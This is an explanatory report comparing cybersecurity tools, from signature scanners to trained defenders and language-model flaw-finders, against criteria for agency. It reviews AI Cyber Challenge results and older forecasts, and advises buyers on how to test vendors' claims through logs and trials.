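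Reliability made the biggest difference to the scores. The winner, Atlantis, scored 392.8 points, compared with 219.4 for Buttercup and 210.7 for RoboDuck. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on but stopped partway through the contest. Another system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw, ran out of computing resources and crashed.

Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler tools under ideal conditions. A standard fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Claude Code, using a model from early 2025, repaired 33 of them when the researchers gave it an input that triggered each flaw. They conclude that a system applying these basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The competing systems are agents, but much of their success came from ordinary engineering that kept them running.

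### The verdicts together

All seven kinds of tool perceive something outside themselves and act on it, though an intrusion detector's only action may be to send an alert. They differ on the other criteria.

| Tool | Mission and constraints | Does it change its actions if they fail? | What starts its activity | Who chooses its actions | Knowledge, memory and learning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
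| Signature scanner | Protect a machine; leave excluded folders alone | No | A request, a timetable or an opened file | Vendor and owner | Knowledge | Not an agent |
| Intrusion detector | Report attacks; usually read-only | No | Arriving data | Vendor and owner | Knowledge, sometimes learning | Not an agent |
| Response playbook | Contain attacks; limited permissions | Only as its author planned | An alert | Its author | Knowledge, a little memory | Not an agent |
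| Worm with fixed steps | Its author's mission; limits in its code | No | Itself, once released | Its author | Knowledge | Not an agent, except on broad definitions |
| Cyber Grand Challenge system | Win the contest; sealed network | Yes, when searching for flaws | Itself, within each round | Itself, using its designers' methods | Knowledge and memory, almost no learning | Agent while it is working |
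| Trained defender | A reward; a short list of actions | Partly or yes, depending on the design | Itself, by regular checks | Itself | Knowledge and memory; learns in training | Agent or borderline, on a test network |
| Language-model flaw-finder | Find and repair flaws; fixed budget | Yes | A new release or a change to the code | Itself | Knowledge and memory; learns within a task | Agent |

These verdicts apply to the designs described, and a product with the same name could be designed differently. If a company added a language model to its playbook that could find another way to contain a machine when isolation failed, the playbook could become an agent.

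### Two older judgements

In 2017, Guarino wrote that no publicly known system had all six traits of an autonomous intelligent agent. The table shows how close defensive tools from 2026 and flaw-finding tools from 2025 come to having all six.

| Guarino's trait | Trained defenders | Language-model flaw-finders |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a particular environment | Yes, a test network | Yes, software projects and the tools that build them |
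| Has sensors and actuators | Yes, alerts and commands | Yes, code, test results and patches |
| Acts toward a goal | Yes, though some get little feedback | Yes, by retrying failed repairs |
| Keeps going over time | For minutes or hours per test | For up to 143 hours, though three of seven stopped early |
| Has a world model and preferences | Yes, in Du and Kiekintveld's design | Partly, in records of suspected flaws and the model's knowledge of code |
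| Learns and revises its model | During training | From failed attempts within a task |

Du and Kiekintveld's defender comes closest to having all six. During its three days of training, it acted on a network, pursued a reward, predicted what would happen and kept revising its world model. Guarino's judgement is therefore out of date for research systems on a generous reading, but still holds on a stricter one. The defender learned with the help of a record of the attacker's true actions, and the researchers didn't test whether it would keep learning after deployment.

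Guarino also listed abilities that were missing in 2017. One was finding weaknesses in software without human help, which the AI Cyber Challenge systems can do. Another was working from mission objectives instead of rigid instructions. Language models have made this much easier because an owner can state the objective in ordinary words. Combining these abilities in one system that also learns safely for months is still difficult.

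The other judgement is a forecast. In 2019, Théron and Kott wrote that autonomous defenders would not be available for daily military use for at least 10 to 15 years, which means not before 2029 to 2034. That date hasn't arrived, so one can only ask whether progress since then makes the forecast look too cautious. Several requirements for an AICA-style defender have moved at different speeds:

- Detecting attacks and carrying out responses: trained defenders do both on test networks, but false alerts still lead them to disrupt healthy machines.
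- Planning: they choose from two to five kinds of action, whereas AICA would have to build responses with many steps and restore damaged systems.
- Running on a small computer: Nyberg and colleagues ran their defenders on an ordinary processor without a separate graphics card, so a vehicle could probably carry one. The flaw-finders relied on cloud computing, which an enemy could cut off.
- Learning from new attacks: the experiments show learning in training, with attackers whose behaviour somebody had scripted.
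- Testing and certification: the test networks had 8 and 37 machines, and Théron and Kott thought that simulations might have to match the full size of the networks to be defended.

Nyberg and colleagues say their approach is still far from practical for a real organisation. The flaw-finders are closer to everyday use, and DARPA offered the teams 1.4 million dollars to adapt them for critical software. But they repair programs before an attack and don't fight malware that is already inside a vehicle. The forecast still looks reasonable for AICA itself, although armed forces may have systems they haven't made public.

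### Mistakes that a log or a trial can reveal

A buyer who sees the word "agent" on a product may assume that the program on each machine makes decisions. Testing the program while it is disconnected from the central server will show what it can do alone. The command log should also record which account issued each command. If most of the difficult commands came from analysts, or from the vendor's staff working remotely, then most of the judgement credited to the product is theirs.

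Software can score well while inactive, as Mayhem did. An assessor should ask for a log of when the software last received data, made a decision and acted, and then repeat the test with the software switched off. That comparison showed that most of Nyberg and colleagues' defenders did worse than no defender on the measure they had been trained to improve.

A log may also record a command as if it were its effect, showing that a defender isolated 20 machines when it only sent 20 commands to isolate them. The log should include a separate check of whether each machine lost its connection, and a trial should include a command that fails without an error message.

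Test networks tend to have too little ordinary activity. When Nyberg and colleagues added simulated employees, costs against the focused attacker rose by 80 per cent for the better trained defender and by 101 per cent for the simple playbook. A trial should therefore include backups, software updates and administrators doing unusual but legitimate work. It should also use a different attacker from the one the defender trained against, because changing the attacker in that experiment affected the results more than anything else the researchers varied. Removing up to three machines made no significant difference.

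A short demonstration can't show whether a product will keep running. Three of the seven AI Cyber Challenge systems stopped during the six-day contest, despite three practice rounds. A trial should last at least as long as the product would normally run between restarts, with the product's activity and use of computing resources recorded every hour.

Claims about learning need to be tested separately. The assessor can present the product with an unfamiliar but harmless imitation of an attack, block all updates from the vendor, and present the same imitation again a few weeks later. If the response is the same, the product probably doesn't learn from experience. If the response improves only after an update, the improvement came from the vendor's work rather than the product's own experience.

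Some vendors may offer a design as evidence that their software is an agent. *Agentic AI Cybersecurity Framework* (Kebande, 2026) describes layers for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, acting and learning, with people overseeing the result. The design covers nearly every criterion for an agent, but it is conceptual, and Kebande leaves a proof of concept to future work. A buyer who receives a similar diagram should ask for the log of one real incident, from the first alert to the last action. CSET recommends that such logs include each action and the software's reasons for it. The reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced the action, so the assessor should check them against what the software did when circumstances changed.

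A product can be an agent even if most of it follows a fixed workflow. Buttercup mostly followed one, yet it repaired flaws that nobody had described to it. If a trial shows that a product finds an unscripted method when its usual one fails, its permissions need the same scrutiny as those of any other agent.
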